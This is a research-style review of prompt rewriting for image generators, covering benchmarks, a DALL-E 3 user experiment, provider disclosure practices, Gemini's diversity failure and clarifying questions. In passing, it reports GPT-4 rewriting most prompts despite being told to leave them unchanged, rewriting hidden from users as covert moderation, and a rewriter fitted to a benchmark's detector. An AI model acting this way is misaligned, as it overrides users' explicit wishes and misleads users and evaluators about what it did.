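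*T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt rewriting in conditions closer to ordinary use, where GPT-4o had to work out each prompt's meaning before rewriting it. The test used 800 prompts and 14 generators. On average, accuracy rose by about 24 points out of 100 for both idioms and indirectly described things, such as "The first mammal successfully cloned from an adult somatic cell in 1996" (Dolly the sheep). It rose by about 13 points for scientific effects and 8 for posters, diagrams and other designs with text.

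The weaker generators gained most. Janus-Pro rose from 36.5 to 62.1 overall and FLUX.1-dev from 47.0 to 69.3, while GPT-Image-1 rose only from 78.7 to 81.1. On designs with text, GPT-Image-1 fell from 86.9 to 83.0. Sun and colleagues looked at the pictures and concluded that the short prompts had left it free to invent good content, while the detailed ones limited it to what was described. A rewriter can apparently hinder a generator that already fills gaps well.

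Newer generators have been tested on WISE Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. *RS-Gen* (2026) notes that WISE Verified uses a different judge, so its scores aren't comparable with the older ones. In *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), Nano Banana Pro scores 87.6 out of 100 and Qwen-Image 2.0 scores 79.5. Nemotron's own generator scores 46.3 alone, 88.6 as part of a system that reasons and uses outside information, and 91.5 when GPT-6 does the reasoning. Missing facts therefore look like a largely solvable problem, though rewriting may account for only some of that gain because the results don't separate the effects of the system's parts.

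WISE deliberately leaves out prompts that depend on a user's unstated preferences. When Niu and colleagues built the benchmark, they removed prompts with several equally plausible pictures and kept those with one answer that a reader could infer. That makes the scoring fair, but it leaves only requests for which everyone is supposed to want the same thing. Even then, the expected answer may not match what the user wants. For "common plants for Mother's Day", WISE expects carnations, but a user whose mother prefers tulips may want those instead.

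### What generators gain and lose

Several reports from 2026 give scores for the same generator with and without rewriting. *APE* (2026) tests several rewriters on short and long prompts from the UniGen benchmark. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) uses OneIG, which has separate scores for alignment, text, reasoning, style and diversity (how much pictures from one prompt differ). The Boogu team uses Qwen-Image-Bench. According to *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026), professional artists helped develop that benchmark's criteria.

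The table converts all scores to a 100-point scale and runs from the largest gain to the largest loss. Points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent, so the direction of a change matters more than its exact size.

| What the score measures | Generator | Without rewriting | With rewriting | Change | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts (UniGen) | Qwen-Image-2512 | 74.9 | 86.7 | +11.8 | *APE* |
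| Creativity (Qwen-Image-Bench) | Boogu base | 47.5 | 56.2 | +8.7 | *Boogu-Image-0.1* |
| Diversity (OneIG) | ERNIE-Image | 16.9 | 24.1 | +7.2 | *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* |
| Reasoning (OneIG) | ERNIE-Image | 29.5 | 35.7 | +6.2 | *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* |
| Objects, counts, colours, positions (GenEval) | Qwen-Image | 86.8 | 92.6 | +5.8 | *Lens* |
| Short prompts (UniGen) | Z-Image-Turbo | 69.3 | 75.0 | +5.7 | *APE* |
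| Written text in the picture (LongText) | Lens | 89.3 | 93.7 | +4.4 | *Lens* |
| Alignment (Qwen-Image-Bench) | Boogu base | 52.6 | 55.6 | +3.0 | *Boogu-Image-0.1* |
| Image quality (Qwen-Image-Bench) | Boogu base | 50.4 | 51.5 | +1.1 | *Boogu-Image-0.1* |
| Long prompts (UniGen) | Qwen-Image-2512 | 88.7 | 87.6 | −1.1 | *APE* |
| Style (OneIG) | ERNIE-Image | 44.7 | 43.1 | −1.6 | *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* |
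| Alignment (OneIG) | ERNIE-Image | 89.1 | 86.8 | −2.3 | *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* |
| Long prompts (UniGen) | Z-Image-Turbo | 81.7 | 76.7 | −5.0 | *APE* |

Rewriting helps most when the prompt leaves a lot to work out or invent, and tends to do slight harm when the prompt already gives the details. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the rewriter, all four generators in *APE* improved on short prompts and got worse on long ones. This may also explain why the Boogu model's score fell on DPG-Bench, which has long prompts. The generators in *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) gained about five points overall on Qwen-Image-Bench. The paper similarly finds little room for improvement on straightforward requests and more on ambiguous, complex or knowledge-heavy ones.

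Rewriting doesn't have to lower scores on long prompts. A rewriter with 4 billion parameters, trained with the method in *APE*, raised the scores of all four generators on short prompts and three of the four on long ones. Before that training, the same model had lowered one generator's score on short prompts from 80.6 to 47.8.

ERNIE-Image's results are the most informative about intent because they report alignment, reasoning and diversity separately as well as an overall score. The overall score rose from 55.4 to 57.5 while alignment fell. The report covers two versions of the generator, each with English and Chinese prompts, and in all four cases alignment fell while reasoning and diversity rose. On average, a user who had described exactly what they wanted would get slightly less of it.

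The gain in diversity is useful because a user who makes several pictures from the same prompt has a better chance that one of them fits. But the score doesn't show whether the pictures cover the meanings users have in mind, such as a mountain and a boot, or differ only in details, such as the weather over the same mountain.

### How a score can rise without helping anyone

A rewriter can be fitted to the test used to evaluate it. The GenEval instruction in *Lens* comes close to this, because it includes advice on arranging objects so that the detector will find them. Lens gained 8.7 points on GenEval and only 2.5 on OneIG. The team didn't run GenEval with the general instruction, so the effect of the advice about the detector is unknown. One hint that GenEval rewards something fairly specific is that GPT-5.5 beat the smaller GPT-OSS as a rewriter by 5.6 points there, while the two scored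 almost the same on OneIG (55.7 and 55.9).

Training a rewriter to improve one score can come at the expense of another. For the rewriters that learned from which picture won, the reward for aesthetics cancelled the gain in matching the prompt. Reporting only the aesthetics score would have hidden that loss.

Scores are also misleading if the judge compares the picture with the rewritten prompt instead of the original. The judge then checks for details the rewriter added and ignores any it removed. The single mother's family portrait would be marked correct for including a father, and a picture of a thin man would pass if the rewriter had dropped the word "fat".

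WISE avoids this by giving its judge the original prompt and the explanation, and T2I-ReasonBench writes its questions from the original prompt and its meaning. Neither study scores the same pictures against both versions of the prompt, so they don't show how much the choice of version matters. This would be easy to measure, since it needs no new pictures.

Human raters may also be unreliable, choosing the prettier picture even when it departs from the request. The closest evidence to a measurement of this comes from the FaithRewriter study, where volunteers ranked an untrained rewriter's pictures above those from the original wording, while automatic judges ranked them below. Looks may have swayed the volunteers, or the judges may have missed something that people noticed. Testing these explanations would require pairs of pictures that differ in looks but match the prompt equally well.

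### Is the preferred picture the intended one?

Even raters who ignore how good a picture looks can't judge whether it matches what a user meant without knowing what the user meant. To compare generators, the Boogu team collected more than 4,000 blind votes on pictures from 1,200 prompts. A vision-language model wrote the prompts while imitating 27 kinds of user, from novices to professionals, and annotators chose the better of two pictures. Their votes show which picture people prefer for a given request, but not whether it matches what a user meant, because no real user made the request.

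In the invented hiking example, suppose a rewriter makes every request produce an attractive picture of a mountain, while the unrewritten prompt produces a plain picture of a mountain or a boot. Outside raters, who see only the five-word request, might prefer the attractive mountain every time. The rewriter would then have a win rate of 100 percent, even though users who wanted a boot would never get one.

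Votes are better evidence of whether users got what they meant when the voters wrote the prompts. On LMArena, a public site that ranks AI models, visitors can type a request and choose between two unlabelled pictures. The Boogu team's annotators and LMArena's voters ranked the generators that appeared in both tests in the same order. So outside raters can apparently stand in for users in judging which generator is better overall. But this agreement doesn't show that they can tell which picture a particular person wanted, because a ranking averages out differences between users.

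The case for trusting preference is stronger when the user has no exact picture in mind. Someone who asks for "a nice living room" may just want to see one they like. Many different pictures would then give a high value of *U*, the user's satisfaction, and the most attractive of them may satisfy the user best. A rater who chooses the more beautiful picture is then not making an error, and a more detailed rewrite of the prompt may produce what the user wanted.

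In one of the Boogu team's examples, the rewriter turned the prompt "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster" into a chalkboard design with three sections, one for each law, illustrated with a book, a shopping cart and a rocket. A teacher who needed something for the classroom wall might have had no particular illustrations in mind and been delighted with the result. The 8.7-point gain in creativity may reflect real value to people like that.

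But it's impossible to tell from a short prompt which kind of user wrote it. Another teacher might type the same words while picturing a plain white sheet that is cheap to print. Rewriting would help the first teacher and hinder the second, and a rater who didn't know what either wanted would probably prefer the chalkboard. To find out whether rewriting recovers what users meant, researchers could ask the people who typed the requests to compare unlabelled pictures made with and without it and say which they would use.

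## What happens when a service rewrites prompts out of the user's sight?

In a target-image task, people try to reproduce a given picture. This can show whether rewriting their prompts brings them closer to what they meant. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) report such a task in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. Some participants used a service that rewrote their prompts without telling them, which was the default for OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

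### A target-image experiment with a hidden rewriter

In December 2023, the researchers recruited 2,059 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid studies. The results cover the 1,893 who made at least ten good-faith attempts and completed a survey. Each person received one of 15 target images, which included business illustrations, graphic designs and photographs of buildings. Each also received one of three systems, chosen at random:

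- DALL-E 2, which took prompts as written
- plain DALL-E 3, with a hidden instruction telling the language model GPT-4 not to change the prompt
- DALL-E 3 with rewriting, OpenAI's default, in which GPT-4 usually added detail or restructured the wording

Participants didn't know which system they were using, or that a program might rewrite their prompts. The screen showed the target image next to their earlier prompts and pictures, so they could see what was still wrong and try again. Everyone earned $4, and those whose best picture was among the 20 percent closest to the target earned another $8.

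The researchers measured closeness as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the target and the new picture from CLIP, the network behind CLIPScore. They averaged the scores of ten pictures per prompt because the quality of a single picture varies by chance. DreamSim, a measure designed to match human judgements of likeness, gave similar results.

People with plain DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL-E 2 (95 percent interval 0.0104 to 0.0224). Their prompts were also 24 percent longer, and they kept more of their wording from one attempt to the next. Nouns and adjectives made up about half of the words in both groups' prompts, so the extra length was probably description rather than padding.

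### How much of the gain came from people

The higher score could come from a better generator, from better prompts, or from both. To separate the two, Jahani and colleagues "replayed" the prompts, running those written for each version of DALL-E on both versions. Let *S*(*p*, *m*) be the average similarity when users of DALL-E *p* wrote the prompts and DALL-E *m* drew the pictures. The total gain then splits into two parts:

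$$S(3,3) - S(2,2) = \underbrace{\left[S(2,3) - S(2,2)\right]}_{\text{better generator}} + \underbrace{\left[S(3,3) - S(2,3)\right]}_{\text{adapted prompts}}$$

The "better generator" part is the improvement DALL-E 3 makes with prompts by people who never used it. The "adapted prompts" part is the further improvement from people writing for DALL-E 3. The researchers reran all the combinations in the same months of 2024, in case OpenAI had changed the generators since the experiment.

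| Who wrote the prompts | What drew the pictures | Gain over DALL-E 2 users on DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| Plain DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
| Plain DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 |

The better generator accounts for 51 percent of the gain and the adapted prompts for 48 percent (0.0079); the percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding. The older generator, DALL-E 2, apparently couldn't make much use of the extra description, since the adapted prompts gained only 0.0020 there, a difference that could easily be chance.

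The even split therefore depends on the order of the steps. If people improve their prompts first and then get the new generator, the prompts contribute only 0.0020 and the generator 0.0144, or 88 percent of the gain. Either way, people who keep writing as they did for the old generator get only about half of the gain.

The estimate for adaptation (p = 0.024) is also less certain than the estimate for the generator, because it compares different people, while the generator estimate compares the same prompts. A line fitted to the gap between the groups rises from a little above 0.01 on the first attempt to more than 0.02 by the tenth, as it should if people are adapting. But on the first attempt, before anyone had seen a picture, the gap was already somewhat larger than the 0.0084 that the generator contributes on average. Some of the apparent adaptation may therefore be a chance difference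 between the groups.

People adapted by trial and error. The more successful participants mostly kept a prompt and refined it, although moderately changing the wording helped after a poor result. When someone happened to get a better picture than their prompt usually produced, they reused more of that prompt in the next attempt and wrote slightly more. None of this required expertise, as participants who said they seldom used generative AI did better on average and frequent programmers did worse.

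### What the rewriter cost

People whose prompts were rewritten scored only 0.0069 higher than people using DALL-E 2. They scored 0.0095 lower than people using DALL-E 3 without rewriting, a loss of 58 percent of DALL-E 3's gain over DALL-E 2. Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

This loss is large enough that DALL-E 3 with rewriting did no better than DALL-E 3 with prompts written for DALL-E 2. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds* reports a gain of 0.0084 when those older prompts went straight to DALL-E 3, compared with 0.0069 with rewriting, though a difference that small could be chance.

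Most of the loss seems to come from the changes to the prompt, and less from their effect on how people learn by trial and error. Jahani and colleagues warn that hidden rewriting can interfere with this learning, because a person who changes one word and gets a different picture can't tell whether the generator responded to that word or GPT-4 wrote something else this time. But in their appendix, plain DALL-E 3 already beat the rewriting version on the first attempt, before anyone had feedback to learn from. People also improved from their first attempt to their best with every system, and the size of the improvement didn't differ consistently between systems.

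The first-attempt result also matters because many users of a commercial service won't try ten times. On first attempts, DALL-E 3 with rewriting was not measurably better than DALL-E 2. It was clearly better only when the researchers compared each person's best attempt, and DALL-E 3 without rewriting did better still in that comparison.

GPT-4 had only the participant's words when it rewrote prompts, and its weakness there did not come from an inability to write good ones. In a side test, the researchers showed the target images to GPT-4V, a version of the model that accepts pictures, and had it write prompts to recreate them. For the target that was easiest to reproduce, its prompts averaged a similarity of 0.944, against 0.892 for the participants' prompts, a difference about three times the whole gain from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3. The researchers give both averages for only this target, so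 it may not be typical. But the result fits the formal account of the problem, in which a rewriter can learn how the generator responds but has no access to the user's intent.

### A large share of a small gain

The 58 percent is a share of a modest improvement of 0.0164, or 0.19 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prompt from the plain DALL-E 3 group would score higher than one from the DALL-E 2 group about 55 percent of the time, and higher than one from the rewriting group about 53 percent of the time. Few users would notice such a small difference from a handful of pictures.

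The interval that Jahani and colleagues report for the loss, 40 to 76 percent, also seems too narrow, because the remaining gain of 0.0069 is barely distinguishable from zero (p = 0.042). A rough calculation from that p-value puts the remaining gain between almost nothing and about 0.0135, so the loss could be anywhere from a sixth of the full gain to nearly all of it. The direction of the effect is more certain, because plain DALL-E 3 did better on first, average and best attempts by both measures of similarity.

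The comparison probably understates the harm, because GPT-4 also rewrote some of the prompts for plain DALL-E 3. OpenAI offered no way to turn rewriting off, so the researchers adapted a sentence from OpenAI's documentation that asks GPT-4 to use the prompt as it is. GPT-4 still changed 59 percent of those prompts. On a scale where 100 means identical text, the similarity between typed and final prompts averaged 77 for plain DALL-E 3 and 44 with rewriting. If the remaining changes also did harm, unrewritten prompts would have done better than plain DALL-E 3.

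A more serious limit is that the participants knew exactly what they wanted, even though their prompts could be incomplete. For a photograph of a blonde woman in a surgical mask with a basket of groceries, one person asked for a stock photo of a woman in black gloves holding the basket during the pandemic, but didn't mention her hair or the mask. Those missing details had a correct answer, so any different detail that GPT-4 invented made the match worse. Someone who types "a nice living room" with nothing particular in mind may welcome invented details. The experiment is good evidence about people with a definite picture in mind, such as someone trying to recreate a lost photograph, but provides little evidence about people who are still deciding.

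The systems are also old. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 from its cloud service on March 4, 2026, according to its *Prompt transformation* page. Today's language models make better inferences than GPT-4 did in 2023, so they may add fewer irrelevant details, but they still have no access to a target image that exists only in the user's head.

### Who can see the rewriting, and who can stop it

OpenAI still rewrites prompts automatically in the Responses API, one of the two main ways developers can use its newer image generators. This API lets a developer's program converse with a language model and have it make pictures during the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, the language model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance" and returns its version in a field called revised_prompt.

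In the guide's example, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter. The request has the same structure as the sentence about the girl with a telescope, but most people would probably give the scarf to the otter too. The revised prompt also adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is heartwarming. A user who wanted a sober nature illustration would have to notice these additions and ask for something else.

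OpenAI lists settings for the tool that control size, quality, file format, compression, background, and whether to make a new picture or edit an existing one, but none that turns off the revision. Developers who want more control can use the separate Image API, which takes the name of the generator and a prompt directly. Its replies can also contain a revised prompt, according to OpenAI's *Images* reference page, so developers would need to check that field to see whether their wording was changed.

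Google gives developers more control over prompt rewriting in its Imagen generators but sometimes less information about it. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the rewriter is on by default for three versions of Imagen 4 and one of Imagen 3. Developers can turn it off in a setting, though Google warns that this may affect image quality and how well the images match the prompt. The service returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words.

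That limit hides the rewriting from the users it is most likely to harm. In *APE*'s benchmark results, rewriting with a general language model helped short prompts and harmed long ones. Someone who writes 60 words has usually made many decisions that a rewriter could undo. Google Cloud warns that Imagen 4 Fast may give poor results when a prompt is complex and the rewriter is on, and recommends turning it off in that case. A developer can turn the rewriter off but can't read the rewritten version of a long prompt to find out what went wrong.

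| Service | Rewrites by default | Who receives the rewritten prompt | Can the developer turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 on Microsoft's cloud, until March 2026 | Yes | The developer | No |
| OpenAI's image tool in the Responses API | Yes | The developer | No setting listed |
| Google's Imagen 4 and one version of Imagen 3 | Yes | The developer, for prompts under 30 words | Yes |

In all three cases, the developer makes these choices, so someone who uses an app built on one of these services sees the rewritten prompt only if the developer displays it. The AI company Venice has a different default, leaving rewriting off until a developer asks for it. Venice's *Prompt enhancement* page says the company's own web app offers the same feature as a "magic wand".

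OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* also assumes that wording matters. It recommends naming materials, lighting and colours, then refining one thing at a time and inspecting the result. The successful participants in the experiment did something similar. This approach works best if the generator receives the user's exact words, and the guide doesn't mention that another model may revise them first. Its examples use the Image API, so the advice may suit its intended readers. It is less reliable for someone who types the same prompts into an app that uses the Responses API.

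### Rewriting for the provider's purposes

A rewriter can also serve the company that runs it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety document published with the generator, gives several reasons for having GPT-4 rewrite prompts in ChatGPT. One is to fill in vague requests and make the pictures more compelling. The others are to enforce OpenAI's rules by removing the names of public figures, describing branded objects in generic terms, and specifying what people look like.

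A generic picture can be more useful than a refusal. A user who mentions a brand of cola in passing may be happy with an unlabelled red can. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* describes such rewriting as a way to let an apparently accidental violation through in an acceptable form, but also calls it a "stealth moderation system". Because the rewriting is hidden, users can't tell a rule from a failure. If someone asks for a drawing of a well-known politician and the rewriter removes the name, they get a picture of a stranger. They may spend several attempts describing the politician's nose and hair, whereas after a refusal, they would have known to stop.

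In an early trial, OpenAI found that pictures of people tended to show someone white, young and female, so it tuned GPT-4 to add more varied descriptions when the user hadn't specified any. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* quotes instructions to state each person's descent and gender, and not to give everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. Under the same system prompt, GPT-4 didn't need permission before generating a picture.

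There is a good case for rewriting prompts this way. A generator fills in unstated details from correlations in its training data, as Hutchinson and colleagues expected in 2022, so leaving the prompt alone isn't neutral. OpenAI gives the example of a violinist playing beside a guitarist, where the prompt doesn't mention the violinist's ethnicity. The violinist tended to look Asian when the prompt called the guitarist Asian, but not when it called the guitarist African.

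Varied descriptions can also help individual users. If a service shows four pictures of a veterinarian, varying the people makes it more likely that one suits the user. If it shows only one, a random choice can help users who wanted something other than the default but may fail those who wanted the default. The strongest reason for variety is that if a million people ask for a veterinarian and nearly all get a young white woman, the service reinforces a stereotype, even if most of them are content with their own picture. Avoiding that is a reasonable goal for a company, but it isn't the same as recovering what each user meant.

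OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that automatic changes may alter a prompt's meaning, carry their own biases, and go against a user's preferences. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human.

OpenAI also scored several set-ups on how well they produced the behaviour it wanted. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step with a specially trained model raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience. Because the scores measure how well each set-up met OpenAI's own goals, even the best one might not have pleased users more.

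Rewriting doesn't reliably achieve the provider's goals either. *Rendering misrepresentation*, from the American think tank Brookings, describes a test in which a request about rich people became a detailed prompt for a party in a grand ballroom. The rewriter added chandeliers, champagne and a classical ensemble but nothing about diversity, and the picture showed none.

### Gemini's pictures of people

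Google had the most public failure of this kind. In February 2024, it began letting its Gemini chatbot make pictures of people, then paused the feature about three weeks later. Users who asked for historical figures got images that included a female pope, a Black founding father of the United States and racially diverse Nazis. Critics included Elon Musk, who called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

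Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He writes that Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people, and to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those naming a specific type of person or a historical setting. Separately, the model became too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

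Raghavan doesn't say that Gemini rewrote prompts, and "tuning" could also mean changes to the model itself. The evidence for rewriting comes from press reports. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* states as fact that the chatbot was rewriting prompts to make the results more diverse. A press report in the AI Incident Database says only that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before sending a prompt to the generator. It adds that Meta's image generator had shown similar behaviour two months earlier.

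In The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, says one possible cause is that terms were added to prompts without users seeing them. For example, "portrait of a chef" might have become "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions. Hidden rewriting is therefore the most likely explanation, but these accounts don't show how much of the failure it caused.

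Gemini's behaviour was also inconsistent. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several other people without giving an ethnicity, and Gemini made them white. Whatever Google had done, it changed some historical pictures that should have stayed as they were and left the usual default in place for some requests that didn't specify ethnicity.

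The historical errors apparently happened because Google's system applied a policy meant for requests like "a teacher" to requests like "German soldiers of the 1930s". The word "teacher" doesn't imply an ethnicity, and any choice will disappoint someone. The request for soldiers implies what most of them looked like, just as "traditional cuisine of the Mid-Autumn Festival" implies mooncakes. A language model could have worked this out without knowing more about the user, and users who wanted an alternative history could have asked for one.

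Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem could be solved but would take a lot of work. A rewriter would have to recognise when a detail is open, when history or culture settles it, and when the user has already decided. Gemini, a commercial system, got this badly wrong. The Boogu team's claim that a good rewriter never makes a picture worse depends on the rewriter telling these cases apart.

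### Could services show what they changed?

Providers' most ordinary reason for rewriting prompts is that beginners write short ones. Microsoft's page on DALL-E 3 gives the example "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline", which rewriting expands from six words to more than 80, adding a setting sun, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. The resulting picture is richer and more detailed than the one made without rewriting. Many people would prefer it, and few beginners would have written the longer prompt themselves.

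The DALL-E experiment gave people a precise goal, so it doesn't refute this, but it is a reason for caution. If rewriting mainly rescued weak prompts, participants' results should have become more alike. Instead, their scores varied more with the rewriter than with plain DALL-E 3. The evidence is mixed, because DALL-E 3 with rewriting appeared to help low scorers most when compared with DALL-E 2. But that gain may have come from the generator itself, since weaker participants also gained most from plain DALL-E 3.

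Even people who accept these reasons can object to secrecy. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, one developer had discovered the added descriptions by accident and wanted OpenAI to disclose the practice. Another replied that customers could judge the pictures and switch services if they didn't like them. OpenAI did describe the practice in its system card, a safety document that developers won't necessarily read before using a generator. Customers also can't tell from a picture alone whether an unwanted detail came from the prompt, the rewriter or the generator.

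Safety doesn't seem to require hiding the changes. On Microsoft's cloud, developers couldn't disable the rewriting for DALL-E 3, but they could read every rewritten prompt, and separate filters checked both prompts and pictures. Google lets developers turn off its Imagen rewriter, so it presumably relies on other safeguards too. A company can insist on a change and still tell the user about it. A user who asked for a politician and got a stranger would then know that describing the politician's face in more detail wouldn't help.

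A drawback of showing the rewritten prompt is that users have to read it. Eighty words about a skyline are a lot for someone who typed six, and a beginner may not know which ones matter. A service could instead highlight the main additions or ask about them before making the picture.

Google already offers a version of this in the web console where developers try out Imagen. Google Cloud's instructions describe a "Help me write" button that displays the enhanced prompt in an editable box. The prompt goes to the generator only after the user inserts the text and presses another button. Someone who entered the Seattle prompt while picturing a grey morning could delete the setting sun before generating the image.

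## How much of what was left out can be guessed, and how much must be asked?

A user who deletes the setting sun from a rewritten skyline prompt gives the system information it couldn't have inferred on its own. The system can also get such information by asking a clarifying question before it makes the image.

### What a guess can supply

Suppose a prompt leaves the style open, and the user is equally likely to want a photograph, a watercolour, a cartoon or a woodcut. A rewriter that picks one style will be right one time in four. A better language model can't improve on that, because rewriting the prompt adds no evidence about what this user wants. Asking the user to choose from the four styles raises the chance to 100 percent, if the user knows which one they want.

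General knowledge makes many questions unnecessary because, in practice, the options are seldom equally likely. If the prompt is for a five-year-old's birthday invitation, perhaps seven in ten people want the cartoon. A rewriter that always chooses the cartoon would then be right 70 percent of the time, and asking would add only 30 percentage points. Asking whether to include mooncakes in a Mid-Autumn Festival picture would add almost nothing, because the guess would almost always be right.

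When a request leaves many details open, a rewriter will probably get at least one wrong, even if each guess is good. If it has a 90 percent chance of guessing each of ten unrelated details correctly, it gets all ten right only 35 percent of the time. Most users don't care about all ten, though, so an assistant that can ask only a few questions has to work out which details matter to the user.

### What a question is worth

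Decision theory has a standard measure for this, the value of information. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, apply it to image requests. Let *h* be the conversation so far, *a* a possible question, *o* the user's answer and *U*(*y*) the user's satisfaction with picture *y*. The value of asking is

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\left[\max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}\left[U(y) \mid h,a,o\right]\right] - \max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}\left[U(y) \mid h\right]$$

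The first term is how good the best picture is likely to be once the user has answered, averaged over the possible answers. The second is how good the best picture is likely to be if the system draws now. A question has no value if the system would draw the same picture whatever the answer.

Their example is a request for an image of a family having breakfast, which the user wants for a furniture catalogue. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right table is worth 80 points out of 100 to this user and the right food is worth 10. The table is equally likely to be oak or walnut, and there are four equally likely breakfasts. Asking about the wood raises the expected score for the table from 40 to 80, a gain of 40 points. Asking about the food raises the expected score for the food from 2.5 to 10, a gain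 of 7.5.

The food was more uncertain than the wood, so an assistant that only tries to reduce its uncertainty would ask about the food, which is the wrong question in this case. If the picture were for a cookery magazine and the weights were swapped, asking about the food would be worth 60 points and asking about the wood 5.

The formula measures only the gain from the next question, so it can undervalue questions that prepare for later ones. With the same four styles and only yes-or-no questions, "Is it a photograph?" raises the chance of a correct guess to one half, and so does "Is it either a photograph or a watercolour?" But one more question is always enough to identify the style after the photograph-or-watercolour question, whereas after "Is it a photograph?" it raises the chance only to three quarters. The formula also gives little value to "What is the picture for?", because the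 answer "a catalogue" doesn't reveal the wood, though it could show which of many open details to ask about next.

### An assistant that maps its own uncertainty

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early assistant, built at Google DeepMind, that asks users about the picture they want. It records its guesses in a "belief graph", which lists the things that may appear, their attributes and how they relate. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph gives a 9 percent chance that the cuisine is American and a 35 percent chance that there is a fork. The user can answer the assistant's questions or edit the graph directly.

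One version of the assistant asks about whatever has the highest score. For an attribute, the score is

$$I(e)\, \cdot\, I(a)\, \cdot\, P(e)\, \cdot\, H(c)$$

where *I*(*e*) and *I*(*a*) are the importance of the thing and of the attribute, *P*(*e*) is the chance that the thing appears, and *H*(*c*) is the entropy of the attribute's possible values, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one value is certain. This is a rough substitute for the value of information. Its weakness is that a language model estimates the importance without regard to who is asking. Hahn and colleagues also use a breakfast as their example, and they rank the food above the wood of the table, which would be wrong for the furniture catalogue. They acknowledge that people differ on this and leave it out for simplicity.

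In a second version, a language model uses the graph to choose the question. A third chooses questions without the graph, following four written principles: don't ask for what the user has already said, reduce uncertainty, stay relevant, and make the question easy to answer. All three put 15 questions to a simulated user, a language model given a detailed description of a target image. The table shows how similar the final pictures were to the targets, with a maximum score of 1.

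| Source of the targets | No questions | Highest score in the graph | Language model with the graph | Language model with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 0.517 | 0.627 | 0.614 | 0.658 |
| ImageInWords (varied images) | 0.515 | 0.555 | 0.565 | 0.588 |
| DesignBench (30 artistic scenes) | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.642 | 0.692 |

Asking helped every time, and the version that chose its questions without the graph did best. The scoring version sometimes asked needless questions, such as whether there was a cake when the prompt had already mentioned one. The second version relied too heavily on the importance scores, even when they were poor. The graph may still be useful as a display that users can correct.

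People also ranked four pictures by closeness to the target, and in more than 80 percent of cases they put one from a question-asking version first. Three of the four pictures came from such versions, so random choice would give 75 percent. For content, raters chose the picture made without questions 18 percent of the time on COCO, 22 percent on ImageInWords and 13 percent on DesignBench. The question-asking versions had a clearer advantage in style. The picture made without questions came from the short prompt with no rewriting, so the test can't separate the benefit of asking from the benefit of a longer prompt.

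### Hiding details to find out what is missing

M R and colleagues needed requests whose missing details they knew, so that they could train an assistant to ask better questions. They made these requests by removing details from complete descriptions, a step they call redaction. The descriptions came from DOCCI, a collection of photographs that people had described in great detail. A language model split each description into single facts, rated each fact's importance from 0 to 1, and wrote a yes-or-no check for it. A program then hid between 1 and 15 of the facts, picking important ones more often, and a language model wrote a natural-sounding request from the rest.

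One such request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole in the corner. It leaves out eight facts, including that the sky is blue, the sign is weathered, and the sign shows a black horse and buggy. A rewriter could easily guess the blue sky but would have little reason to guess the horse and buggy, which was rated the most important of the eight.

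Of 2,000 descriptions, 479 contained at least the required 20 facts, and the team reserved 78 of those for testing. The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open language model with 8 billion parameters. It received the request, asked its questions one at a time, and wrote a description of 100 to 180 words for the image generator.

A second language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, played the user. It had the full description but could reveal only what the assistant asked about. If a question covered several things, it had to answer only the most relevant one. If a question was too open-ended, it replied "Ask me about one specific thing", and if the description didn't contain the answer, it said it had no preference. A "patient" user answered every question, while an "impatient" one could stop at any point.

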